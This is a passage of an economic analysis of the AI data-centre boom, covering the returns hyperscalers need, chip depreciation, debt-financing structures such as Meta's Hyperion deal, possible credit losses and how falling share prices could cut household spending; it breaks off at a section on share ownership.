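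The speed of sales growth matters more than the present gap. OpenAI's sales nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), and Anthropic's rose twelvefold, so their combined sales grew more than fivefold. A second year at even half that pace would bring the total above $190 billion. But the requirement would also double, to about $390 billion, if the five companies spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, as the Wachters expect.

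Investors in Anthropic were already counting on several more years of rapid growth. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that from its third-quarter level, Anthropic would have to grow 50% to 60% a year. That is slower than its recent growth, but very few companies of its size have sustained that rate.

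### What the companies must believe

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 take the spending as given and ask how much more productive AI would have to become to make it worthwhile.

They begin with the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, and assume that it was just enough to replace what wore out that year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies must have owned $620 billion of it. Then AI becomes more productive by some factor, m. In the Wachters' model a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns only the return that investors require (15%) plus wear (25%). The amount worth owning rises in step with productivity, from $620 billion to $620 billion times m. The companies need to make up the difference, replace $155 billion of old equipment in the first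 year, and replace m times as much in each of the next three years. In billions of dollars:

spending over four years = 620 × (m − 1) + 155 + 3 × 155 × m

The Wachters put spending for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. Once the new equipment is in place, the AI sector would produce 2.7 times as much as before. If the increase were smaller, the investment would lose money.

So far the method uses investment data. To reach 2030, the Wachters assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

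| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The wide range of results, from 5% to 58%, comes from the 50% assumption. The Wachters chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and no investment figure supports it over 20% or 80%. The factor of 2.7 is better supported, although 44% of the spending behind it is their own estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies had published a forecast. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the factor would be 2.4. It falls to 2.2 if equipment wears out at 15% a year instead of 25%.

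A more basic limitation is that spending shows what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. The Wachters acknowledge this and describe two ways it could happen. The companies could be collectively too optimistic, or each could be investing as if it would win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Even when the Wachters treat each company as the market's sole survivor, the required improvement ranges from a factor of 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

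The wider economy shows little sign of such a jump yet. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and think the recent improvement in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. The Wachters' model doesn't require a visible effect at this stage, because the AI sector started at about 3% of the economy. Still, companies have committed the money well ahead of the evidence, and the Wachters write that the buildout "will be the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the boom fails to appear.

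The first row of the table matters most for Jefferies' warning. In that case, AI succeeds and its productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, but investment still settles at $441 billion a year, about 40% below the $755 billion forecast for 2026, because building up a stock of equipment takes more spending than maintaining it. AI capex could therefore fall steeply after 2030 even if expectations for the technology prove correct.

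### How long a chip earns money

Jefferies contrasts short-lived chips with long-lived fibre-optic cable. An asset's lifespan affects its yearly cost because companies spread the cost over the asset's expected life, a charge known as depreciation. $100 billion of chips costs $25 billion a year over four years, while the same amount of cable costs $4 billion a year over 25 years.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Depreciation plus a 10% return |
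|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | $40.2 billion |
| 4 years | $25.0 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $23.0 billion |
| 25 years | $4.0 billion | $11.0 billion |

Annual depreciation per dollar invested is about six times as high for chips as for cable. When the annual cost also includes a return for investors, chips cost less than three times as much, because money invested in cable stays tied up for decades and must earn a return throughout. Jefferies is right that chips must earn more, but comparing lifespans alone exaggerates the difference.

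How long chips last is disputed, and the companies have mostly changed their own estimates in ways that raise their reported profits. Before 2022, large technology companies usually assumed that servers would last three to four years. Wachter and Wachter trace the later changes through the companies' filings. Microsoft and Alphabet went from four years to six, which added $3.7 billion to Microsoft's operating income for the year and cut Alphabet's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Meta went from four years to five and a half in three stages. Amazon went from three years to six, then in February 2025 cut the estimate for some of its equipment to five years because AI was developing so quickly. It also took a $920 million charge for equipment it had retired early.

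These choices have a growing effect on reported profit, though not on how much cash a company spends. If two-thirds of the $755 billion forecast for 2026 goes on equipment, depreciation on that year's purchases would be $84 billion a year over a six-year life and $126 billion over a four-year life, a difference of $42 billion a year. Amazon's reversal is the strongest evidence in the filings because it reduced profit, and the company had no obvious reason to make it except that the equipment was going out of date.

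In practice, a chip's life ends when customers will no longer pay enough to cover its electricity and upkeep. In late 2026 that point still seemed some way off for most chips, since customers will pay to use even old ones when capacity is so scarce. Microsoft could not meet demand, and Anthropic was paying a premium for computing power at short notice.

The price of AI itself, by contrast, has fallen. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and the average market price fell 52% from its May high to $0.98 per million tokens, according to Wood's October letter. Newer chips produce more tokens for the same electricity, so their owners can withstand falling prices for longer. Some of the drop may only reflect customers switching to cheaper Chinese models, and lower prices hurt chip owners less if people respond by using more AI. But if demand stopped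 growing while prices kept falling, the oldest chips would be the first to lose money.

### Short lives in a slump

A short life also means that a surplus of chips soon disappears. Suppose a company has $100 billion of equipment, evenly spread in age, but needs only $70 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, $25 billion of it wears out each year, and the company can start buying again after about 14 months. If it lasts 25 years, only $4 billion wears out each year, and the company buys nothing for seven and a half years.

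In both cases the suppliers lose $30 billion of orders. When equipment has a short life, that loss falls within little more than a year, so the slump is deeper but much shorter. A construction firm or chip maker with savings might survive 14 months without orders but would have little hope of surviving seven years. The company that bought the equipment doesn't benefit from the shorter slump, because its unused chips will be out of date by the time demand recovers.

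However, most of the equipment that companies own in late 2026 will be new, rather than evenly spread in age. The Wachters' five companies will have done half of their 2023 to 2026 spending in 2026 and only a tenth in 2023. If equipment lasts four years, a tenth of it would wear out in 2027 and another 15% in 2028, so a 30% surplus at the end of 2026 would last until early 2029, almost twice as long as in the simple example. Over those two years the companies would have little reason to buy anything. The 30% is only an illustration, and growing demand would use up the surplus sooner. But the usual reassurance that a glut of chips clears quickly is weakest just after a surge in buying.

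### Where the hyperscalers' profits came from

The argument against alarm in January rested on the big technology companies' profits, which Goldman Sachs had put at two or three times their investment. In October Wood criticised the quality of those profits. By his figures, the combined profit of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion, in the four quarters to June 2026. Over the same period their "other non-operating income" rose by $224 billion. That income consists mainly of unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of shares the companies own but have not sold. Wood attributes the whole increase in profit to rising valuations of AI start-ups.

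He described a circle in which the hyperscalers invest in AI developers, the developers spend the money on the hyperscalers' computing power, and the hyperscalers then record a gain when the developers' valuations rise.

Wood's starting point matches the companies' filings, which show that the four made a combined net profit of about $360 billion in the year to June 2025 ($581 billion less the $222 billion increase). But companies report non-operating income before tax, while net profit is after tax. At the federal rate of 21%, gains of $224 billion add about $177 billion to net profit. They would explain about four-fifths of the increase and leave some $45 billion from ordinary business. That is growth of about 12%, which is respectable for companies whose depreciation was rising quickly. Wood's claim is too strong, but most of the increase did come from paper gains.

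Wood also noted that the reported earnings per share of large listed companies had grown 18% a year for three years, while the profits of non-financial companies in the national accounts had grown only 5%. The national accounts leave out gains on investments, so such a gap would be expected if his argument is right. But the two measures also differ in other ways. For example, listed companies earn more abroad and raise earnings per share by buying back their own shares.

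Other investors were much more optimistic about the same companies, though they were not replying to Wood. A month before Wood's letter, another Jefferies report put AI's potential market above $25 trillion and included Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet among its preferred shares, according to 财闻's *杰富瑞：AI潜在可触及市场逾25万亿美元，首选微软、亚马逊及Alphabet等* (2026). The hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman said in a letter that revenue growth would very probably beat analysts' forecasts, and he favoured the cloud giants over chip makers, according to ויטמן's *ביל אקמן במכתב אופטימי לעתיד ה־AI* (2026). If they are right about revenue, it matters little how much of 2026's profit was on paper.

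Companies cannot, however, pay for data centres with unrealised gains. Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending, is mostly unaffected by disputes over depreciation and valuations. Across the four hyperscalers it reportedly fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expected it to turn negative in the third. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year. In January the hyperscalers could have paid for their AI capital spending without outside funding, but by the autumn Amazon could not, and the others had much less cash to spare.

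## Who lends the money and who would bear the losses

If a $10 billion data centre turns out to be worth only $6 billion, someone loses $4 billion. If Microsoft paid for it in cash, its shareholders bear the whole loss, and nobody else has to change their plans. If the owner borrowed $9 billion of the cost, the owner loses $1 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Whether the damage spreads further depends on who the lenders are. A pension fund with few debts of its own just becomes poorer. A bank, which borrows most of what it lends, may have to cut back its lending, which could leave a house builder with no connection to AI unable to get a loan.

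Jefferies expected fears of over-building to spread to the lenders that had financed the construction. The harm to the rest of the economy would depend on who those lenders are and how much they have borrowed themselves.

### From cash to borrowed money

Furman (2026) calculates in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that the five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash from their businesses on capital spending in 2024 and 95% of it over the latest four quarters. He also cites figures from the data company FactSet showing that new borrowing paid for about 9% of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects spending by the four hyperscalers and Oracle to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Wood's October letter included a forecast that the four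 hyperscalers would have free cash flow of −$13 billion in the third quarter.

The companies borrowed a third of the money, even though their own cash could have covered 95% of it, because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and invest in AI developers. They could give up some of that before cutting back on data centres, so they depend on lenders less than the one-third figure suggests.

Bonds are the most visible part of the borrowing. The five companies sold an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, then about $120 billion in 2025, according to Stefan Hepp of the University of Chicago's business school in *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* By early October 2026 they had sold another $229 billion, 龙 reports, citing Wood's letter. Investors were still lending to the strongest companies on easy terms, and the extra interest that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta pay had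 risen by only 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points since June.

The companies also rent data centres that other firms build. A long lease commits the tenant to years of payments, much as a loan does, but accounting rules keep it off the balance sheet until the lease begins. In February the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data-centre leases that the five had signed but not yet started, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, in a study that Wood also cites, estimated all their hidden obligations at $1.65 trillion in mid-2026, more than the debt they report.

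These leases probably make a sudden stop less likely, because a developer with a signed tenant can keep building after the tenant loses enthusiasm. But Hepp points out that a ten-year agreement gives a lender little protection if the customer can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

Hepp has mapped the money that lenders have already handed over, which excludes leases that have not started.

| Type of debt | Amount | What repayment depends on |
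|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | The company's whole business |
| Loans for particular data centres | $250 billion | Rent from the tenants |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Mostly the individual borrower |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Packaged claims on income from the assets |
| Loans secured on chips and similar assets | $35 billion | The borrower's customers and the resale value of the chips |

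The total is a little under $1.1 trillion, and about half of it is the hyperscalers' own bonds. The private-credit figure is Hepp's estimate, because the funds that make these loans disclose much less than companies that sell bonds.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The best-documented deal is for Hyperion, a roughly $30 billion Meta campus with about two gigawatts of capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh analyzes the deal in detail.

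Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The two put the campus into a joint venture called Beignet, which borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025 to pay for the campus. The owners had to cover the remaining 10% or so of the cost, so a 10% fall in the campus's value would wipe out their stake. By comparison, Meta's own debt at the end of 2025 was 25% of its assets by book value.

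Meta will be the only tenant. It has agreed to five successive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds fall due. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. At each renewal Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The venture then tries to sell whatever Meta gives up, and if the sale brings in less than a minimum fixed in the contract, Meta pays the difference.

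If Meta left in 2033, with a guaranteed minimum of $20 billion and a best offer of $12 billion (both amounts are invented), it would pay the $8 billion difference and the lenders would get their money back. They would lose money only if Meta could not pay or if the guarantee fell short of the remaining debt. Meta therefore still bears most of the risk, which makes the 90% borrowing less dangerous than it looks. The lenders are relying on one of the world's most profitable companies, and Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself.

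Meta's accounts don't show the risk. Meta will either renew the leases and owe rent or leave and owe whatever the guarantee requires, but it reports neither as a debt. 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* that Van Nieuwerburgh told a podcast by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, that US rules require a company to record such an obligation only if its probability reaches about 70%. If Meta is 60% likely to renew and 40% likely to leave, it doesn't have to record either obligation. He calls this a "probability vacuum" and wants the rules changed, though Meta is following them.

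Meta pays more to borrow this way. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than it would probably have paid to borrow directly, which adds over $5 billion of interest over their life. In return, investors can keep valuing Meta as a software company with few physical assets. The BIS calls this kind of arrangement "shadow borrowing".

### When the collateral is chips

Other deals involve financially weaker tenants and assets that lose value faster. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall on the safer portion of the loans. Epoch AI, a research group, describes this as vendor-supported financing. Broadcom sells more chips, and Anthropic can borrow more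 cheaply because investors trust Broadcom's longer record and more varied income.

Hepp objects that Broadcom would probably have to pay just when it could least afford to. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, other AI developers would probably be in trouble too, so used chips would flood the market and Broadcom would lose orders for new ones. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before 2008, which had guaranteed so many similar securities that they could not pay when those securities failed together.

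Neoclouds, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, are under the most strain. CoreWeave issued unsecured bonds at 9.6% interest, and by late November 2026 their price had fallen so far that they yielded about 15%. Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12% of the insured amount each year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies around a 20% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. Insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3%, four times as much as a year earlier. Oracle is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI.

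A higher interest rate raises the price a neocloud must charge. A company that borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays it over five years needs $261 million a year at 9.6% and $298 million at 15%, or 14% more. A hyperscaler could rent out the same chips for less because it borrows at lower rates. Lenders can therefore stop a neocloud's growth long before it defaults, though part of its business may move to a stronger company instead of disappearing.

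### How large the losses could be

In a BIS bulletin published two days before ANI reported the Jefferies warning, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that AI financing posed "moderate" risks to financial stability. They found that private-credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private-credit lending, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. But only about a fifth of private-credit funds had made any of these loans, which made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Most of the funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so investors cannot all demand it back at once.

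In the bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues worried mainly that lenders and shareholders were pricing AI inconsistently. Private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and other companies 6.1, as if AI were an ordinary risk, while share prices implied extraordinary profits. They concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. But both prices could be justified if AI investment has a small chance of enormous success, because shareholders gain from every extra dollar of profit, while a lender receives the same interest however well the company does.

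The BIS later became more pessimistic. Its annual report in June named AI capital spending, circular deals and poorly disclosed pledges of assets as systemic risks, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), written by BIS staff in October, described a rising share of long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

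Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that US projects will need about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway or telecoms booms took. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that debt will fund about 40% of $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, and that private credit will supply about 70% of that debt. The hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money and leave outsiders to finance the buildings and power supply. He therefore expects loans to cover 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply, a much higher share than for the investment as a whole.

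Van Nieuwerburgh observes that hyperscalers own some data centres and rent others, and would probably fill their own first if they needed less computing power. A modest fall in total demand could then cause a large fall in demand for rented space, which would be bad for the outside lenders. Lenders also face delays in getting electricity and chips, and the risk that new equipment may not fit old buildings. Even so, in his March draft he thought it would be "premature" to call the sector a systemic risk, and he repeated that view on the October podcast.

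His two loss estimates have circulated more widely than his analysis. Defaults on data-centre loans would cost about $50 billion if the boom ended now, and could cost $2 trillion if it ended after several more years of heavy borrowing. Both figures come from *“互联网泡沫+次贷危机”，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, and neither is in his March draft. According to the article, the $2 trillion excludes the effects of falling share prices. It gives no default rate, recovery rate or date for either estimate, so readers cannot check them properly.

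Hepp's stress test, which assumes a severe loss of confidence in AI, produces credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the debt he counts. Van Nieuwerburgh's $50 billion, less than 0.2% of US GDP, is slightly below that range, so a loss of that size is plausible in a 2026 bust.

The $2 trillion loss is harder to account for. If debt paid for 40% of the entire $10.3 trillion, lenders would have advanced about $4.1 trillion by 2032, and a $2 trillion loss would be almost half of that. At the top of Hepp's range, they would lose about $540 billion. Losing $2 trillion would therefore take much more borrowing than Morgan Stanley's proportion implies, or a much worse collapse than Hepp's. It may be possible as an extreme case, but it is a poor central forecast. It is easier to believe that a bust would cost lenders more the longer the companies build with borrowed money.

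Hepp and Van Nieuwerburgh also disagree about how much debt already exists. On the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh put the debt in structures like Hyperion's at a preliminary $1.4 trillion, with banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of it. Hepp finds only about $545 billion outside the hyperscalers' own bonds. The two may be counting different things, but a gap this large shows that outsiders can see little of this debt.

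The sources agree more closely on who would lose first. Hepp expects the losses to fall mainly on private-credit funds, and through them on pension plans, university endowments and insurers owned by private-equity firms. Banks tend to hold the safer loans, which are repaid before the others. That is reassuring if losses stay near $100 billion, but less so if they approach $2 trillion, because losses that large would wipe out the investors who absorb them before the banks do.

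### The order backlog and the comparison with 2008

In his October letter, Wood compared the cloud companies to property lenders before 2008. He argues that they are in effect making huge unsecured loans to two unprofitable customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and building on the assumption that those customers will pay. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had a combined backlog of $2.34 trillion in work that customers had signed for but the companies had not yet delivered, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of it.

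The two developers account for half of the backlog, about $1.17 trillion, which is nearly 11 times what they together earn in a year at their third-quarter rate. They can pay only if their revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. The risk depends heavily on OpenAI's share of the $1.17 trillion, because OpenAI is the weaker of the two, but Wood's figures, as reported, do not show how the total is split.

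But an order is different from a loan. A bank that made a mortgage in 2006 had already handed over the money. If OpenAI stops paying Microsoft in 2028, Microsoft can stop supplying it and offer the chips to someone else. Microsoft would lose the difference between what the equipment cost and what other customers will pay for it, plus any unpaid bills. That loss could be very large after a general collapse in demand, but it would still be much less than the value of the order, which includes years of electricity and maintenance that Microsoft had not yet provided and profit it had not yet earned. The same loss could bankrupt a neocloud, which has to repay its own lenders whether or not the customer pays.

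Wood's comparison is stronger on secrecy and on the connections between companies. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) finds that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. In deals between AI firms, 46.4% of the money went to a company that was also the investor's supplier or customer. If such a customer fails, the investor loses both its stake and its sales to that company. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that lenders are making data-centre mortgages in order to sell them on, as lenders did with mortgages before 2008, which gives them less reason to check the loans carefully. In Cailianshe, Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former governor of the Federal Reserve, said he thinks nobody fully understands the web of cross-guarantees. He considers a repeat of 2008 unlikely but would bet that an AI bust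 would cause more damage than the dotcom bust did.

The listed funds that make many private-credit loans have borrowed far less, relative to their capital, than the firms that held the riskiest assets in 2007. Furman writes that those firms had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own capital or more, much of it overnight. At 30 times, a fall of little more than 3% in the value of its assets would make a firm insolvent, and overnight lenders can refuse to renew their loans the next morning. The listed funds have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their own capital. Their assets would have to fall by about half before their lenders lost anything, and their debts last for years.

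Large banks have capital ratios of about 13%, far higher than in 2007. Household debt has fallen from a peak of 98% of GDP to 66%, so fewer families would have to cut their spending to keep up with loan payments. Some measures are worse than in 2007, including business debt and uninsured bank deposits.

Furman also argues that lenders are already nervous. The crisis of 2008 began with securities that almost everyone considered safe, whereas anyone lending to CoreWeave at 15% knows they may not be repaid. This is persuasive about CoreWeave, but by the same reasoning, the place to look for trouble is among the debts that investors do consider safe, such as the Hyperion bonds and the notes guaranteed by Broadcom. These have investment-grade ratings or prices, and they depend on the same demand for AI. They differ from the mortgage securities of 2007 in that their main buyers do not finance them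 with overnight loans.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute also sees less danger than in 2008, because he does not think the AI boom has the "extremely fragile financing structures" of the housing bubble. He offers this judgement in a briefing mainly about household wealth. The economist Paul Krugman is more uneasy. He expects bad private-credit loans to do less damage than bank losses did in 1930 or shadow-bank losses in 2008, because the funds that make the loans aren't banks. But he adds that the funds "aren't exactly not banks either", and he worries about the wider growth of weakly regulated lenders. Banks lend to these funds, so they could still bear some of the losses.

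### Could the lenders end the boom?

Wood thinks the credit market, not the stock market, will determine when the AI boom ends, because a boom funded by credit ends if lenders stop lending. His precedent is Thailand in 1997, where he says growth stopped because creditors noticed the problem, not because productivity had disappointed.

Jefferies' warning may well be right about the neoclouds and OpenAI's data-centre builders. The four hyperscalers are different because most of their money still comes from customers. Analysts expected them to increase their capital spending from $723 billion in 2026 to $993 billion in 2027. Their free cash flow was already close to zero, so much of the extra $270 billion would have to come from faster sales growth or from lenders. Without either, spending would level off at $723 billion instead of collapsing.

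In a harsher case, the four would also have to cut the third of their spending that new borrowing has been covering, or about $240 billion. If all of it was for US data centres and 73% of the cost was imported, as in the earlier example, the cut would directly reduce US output by about $65 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Cuts by neoclouds and developers would add to that.

Lenders would also be unlikely to all stop lending at once. Hepp expects a bust to take the form of failed refinancings, delayed projects and private write-downs, because many of these loans rarely trade and their owners cannot easily withdraw. That makes a banking panic less likely, but it could leave builders short of money for years.

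## How falling share prices would reach household spending

When share prices fall, people who own shares tend to spend less, even if their pay stays the same. Economists call this the wealth effect. Someone whose retirement account drops from $500,000 to $400,000 may put off buying a car. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, an article for France's central bank, Bigot and Espic (2026) point out that rising wealth also makes it easier to borrow and reduces the need to save for emergencies. A fall in wealth would make borrowing harder and increase the need to save.

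ANI's account of the Jefferies report, which Editorji reprinted, doesn't mention the wealth effect. It lists consumption, at 61% of growth, and AI investment, at 44%, as separate contributors. But the hopes that led companies to build data centres also raised share prices, so part of the 61% may also have depended on AI. Furman calculates that about two-fifths of the rise in the US stock market's total value since ChatGPT's launch came from seven companies. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

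A small percentage fall in consumption can do more damage than a large fall in construction. Consumption was 67.6% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026), while Furman puts data centres and their equipment at about 2.5%. Households also spend much of their money on things like rent, health care and restaurant meals, which mostly come from within the country, whereas most of the money for a data centre goes abroad.

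### Did rising wealth produce half of consumption growth?

US consumption grew 2.1% in 2025, despite new tariffs and high inflation. To find out why, Bigot and Espic built an equation that links each quarter's consumption growth to changes in unemployment and to growth in income, government benefits, household borrowing and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They also estimated a long-run relationship between spending, income and wealth, separating the wealth of the highest-income fifth of households from everyone else's because richer people spend less of each extra dollar. If households spend more than this relationship implies, the equation predicts slower spending growth in later quarters until the gap closes.

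The equation was fitted to data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied to later years. It implies that rising household wealth accounted for around half of consumption growth in 2025. That is about one percentage point of consumption growth, or 0.7 points of GDP growth.

The result covers all household wealth, including houses. Chinn, on Econbrowser, attributes it to share wealth alone, a stronger claim than Bigot and Espic make. Shares probably account for most of the effect, since their prices rose so much and the equation shows no significant short-term effect from house prices.

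A bigger doubt is that the data stop in 2019. If households have responded less to wealth since the pandemic, the equation overstates how much spending came from wealth. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), estimates that wealth effects from rising financial assets added only 0.1 points to US growth in 2025. INSEE was discussing the AI boom, so its figure may leave out gains unrelated to AI. That would not explain the whole gap, because two-fifths of Bigot and Espic's 0.7 points is still nearly 0.3. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) attributes almost a third of the increase in consumer spending since the pandemic began to wealth.

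If Bigot and Espic are right, consumption growth would drop from 2.1% to about 1% once wealth stopped rising, so the economy could slow even without a fall in share prices.

### How much spending follows each dollar

Economists usually express the wealth effect as the change in yearly spending, in cents, for each dollar change in wealth. Chinn attributes an estimate of 2.7 cents per dollar of share wealth to Bigot and Espic, but their article contains no such figure. It probably comes from *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note that Bigot and Espic drew on. Beach and colleagues estimate that since 2012 spending has changed by 2.7 cents for each dollar change in household wealth of any kind, down from 3.3 cents before. For shares alone, they find a response only slightly above 1 cent, compared with just over 5 cents for housing.

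They attribute the decline to changes in who owns wealth. The fifth of households with the highest incomes spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and the other four-fifths spend 7.5 cents. An average of 2.7 cents implies that the top fifth own about 72% of all wealth. Their share has grown, and since 2009 almost all of that growth has come from equities. A $3 trillion loss would reduce annual spending by $24 billion if the top fifth bore all of it, and by $225 billion if the other households did.

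*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) uses a different method to arrive at 3.2 cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Share prices and spending both rise when people expect good times, so they can rise together even if higher share prices don't cause the spending. To address this, the study compares parts of the United States where people owned different amounts of shares. When the national market rose, employment and pay at businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, increased more in places with more share wealth. Industries that sell to the whole country showed no such effect, as would be expected if local shareholders were spending their gains.

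Estimates of how much household spending changes for each dollar change in wealth range from 1 to 5 cents. Bivens takes 2 cents as the standard figure in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* The economist Dean Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) uses 3 cents and reports Furman's estimate that the response since the pandemic has been 1 cent. Ma (2025) reports an Oxford Economics estimate of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.

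| Estimate | Type of wealth | Cents per dollar | Cut in yearly spending after a $3 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Baker | Shares, since the pandemic | 1 | $30 billion |
| Beach and colleagues | Shares | Slightly over 1 | Just over $30 billion |
| EPI | Shares | 2 | $60 billion |
| Beach and colleagues | All household wealth, since 2012 | 2.7 | $81 billion |
| Baker | Shares | 3 | $90 billion |
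| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | Shares | 3.2 | $96 billion |
| Oxford Economics, in Ma | Shares | 5 | $150 billion |

The lowest estimates are hard to reconcile with Bigot and Espic's result. Half of consumption growth in 2025 was about $220 billion. If households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, they would have needed about $8 trillion of extra wealth to spend that much more, which is plausible, especially if they were still adjusting to gains from earlier years. If they spend 1 cent, they would have needed $22 trillion, more than half of the $40 trillion of shares that Bivens says they owned in early 2026.

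The study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues provides the most convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it predates the AI boom, whose gains may have gone to people who spend less of them. A range of 1 to 3 cents per dollar of share wealth seems reasonable, which puts 2.7 cents near the top.

### A small fall and a large one

In early November 2026 shareholders lost about $3 trillion in a week, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). At 2.7 cents per dollar, the effect on spending would be

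$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion a year

Americans were spending about $22.5 trillion a year, so this drop in spending would equal 0.36% of consumption, or 0.24% of GDP. That is less than two months' normal growth in spending.

A repeat of 2000 to 2002, when Baker says the market fell 50%, would be far more serious. The dollar loss would depend on how much stock households own, and published figures differ widely. Bivens' figure was $40 trillion, while Baker's calculations imply $80 trillion in November, perhaps because they cover the whole market, including shares that foreigners own. Prices had also risen between the two estimates. Households' shareholdings grew by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Federal Reserve data in *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026).

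If households own $60 trillion in shares, a middle figure, a 50% fall in prices would cost them $30 trillion. If they spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $810 billion a year, which is 3.6% of consumption or 2.4% of GDP. The cut would be $540 billion if they own $40 trillion in shares and $1.08 trillion if they own $80 trillion. At 1 cent per dollar lost, the cut in the middle case would be $300 billion.

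Furman puts data-centre spending at about $840 billion a year and assumes that 75% of it goes on imports, so stopping all of it would directly remove about $210 billion of US output. If households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose, they would cut their spending by the same amount after losing $7.8 trillion, or 13% of the value of their shares. If they spend only 1 cent less, their shares would have to fall by 35%. Reducing US output by $210 billion would take somewhat larger falls, because part of the cut in spending would be on imported goods.

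A 13% fall is fairly ordinary. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, counts five falls of more than 25% in the S&P 500 since the mid-twentieth century. It examines falls of 25%, 35% and 50%, and projects cuts in consumption that are "sizable by historical standards".

Bivens and Baker reach very different conclusions about a crash, mainly because they assume losses of different sizes. Bivens supposes that share prices fall by a quarter, which costs households $10 trillion and reduces spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks an otherwise healthy economy would probably avoid a recession. Baker supposes a 30% fall that destroys $24 trillion and reduces spending by $720 billion. Baker says this would almost certainly cause a recession if AI investment also collapsed. Baker's loss is 2.4 times as large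 as Bivens', but the cut in spending per dollar lost is only 1.5 times as large.

### Who owns the shares

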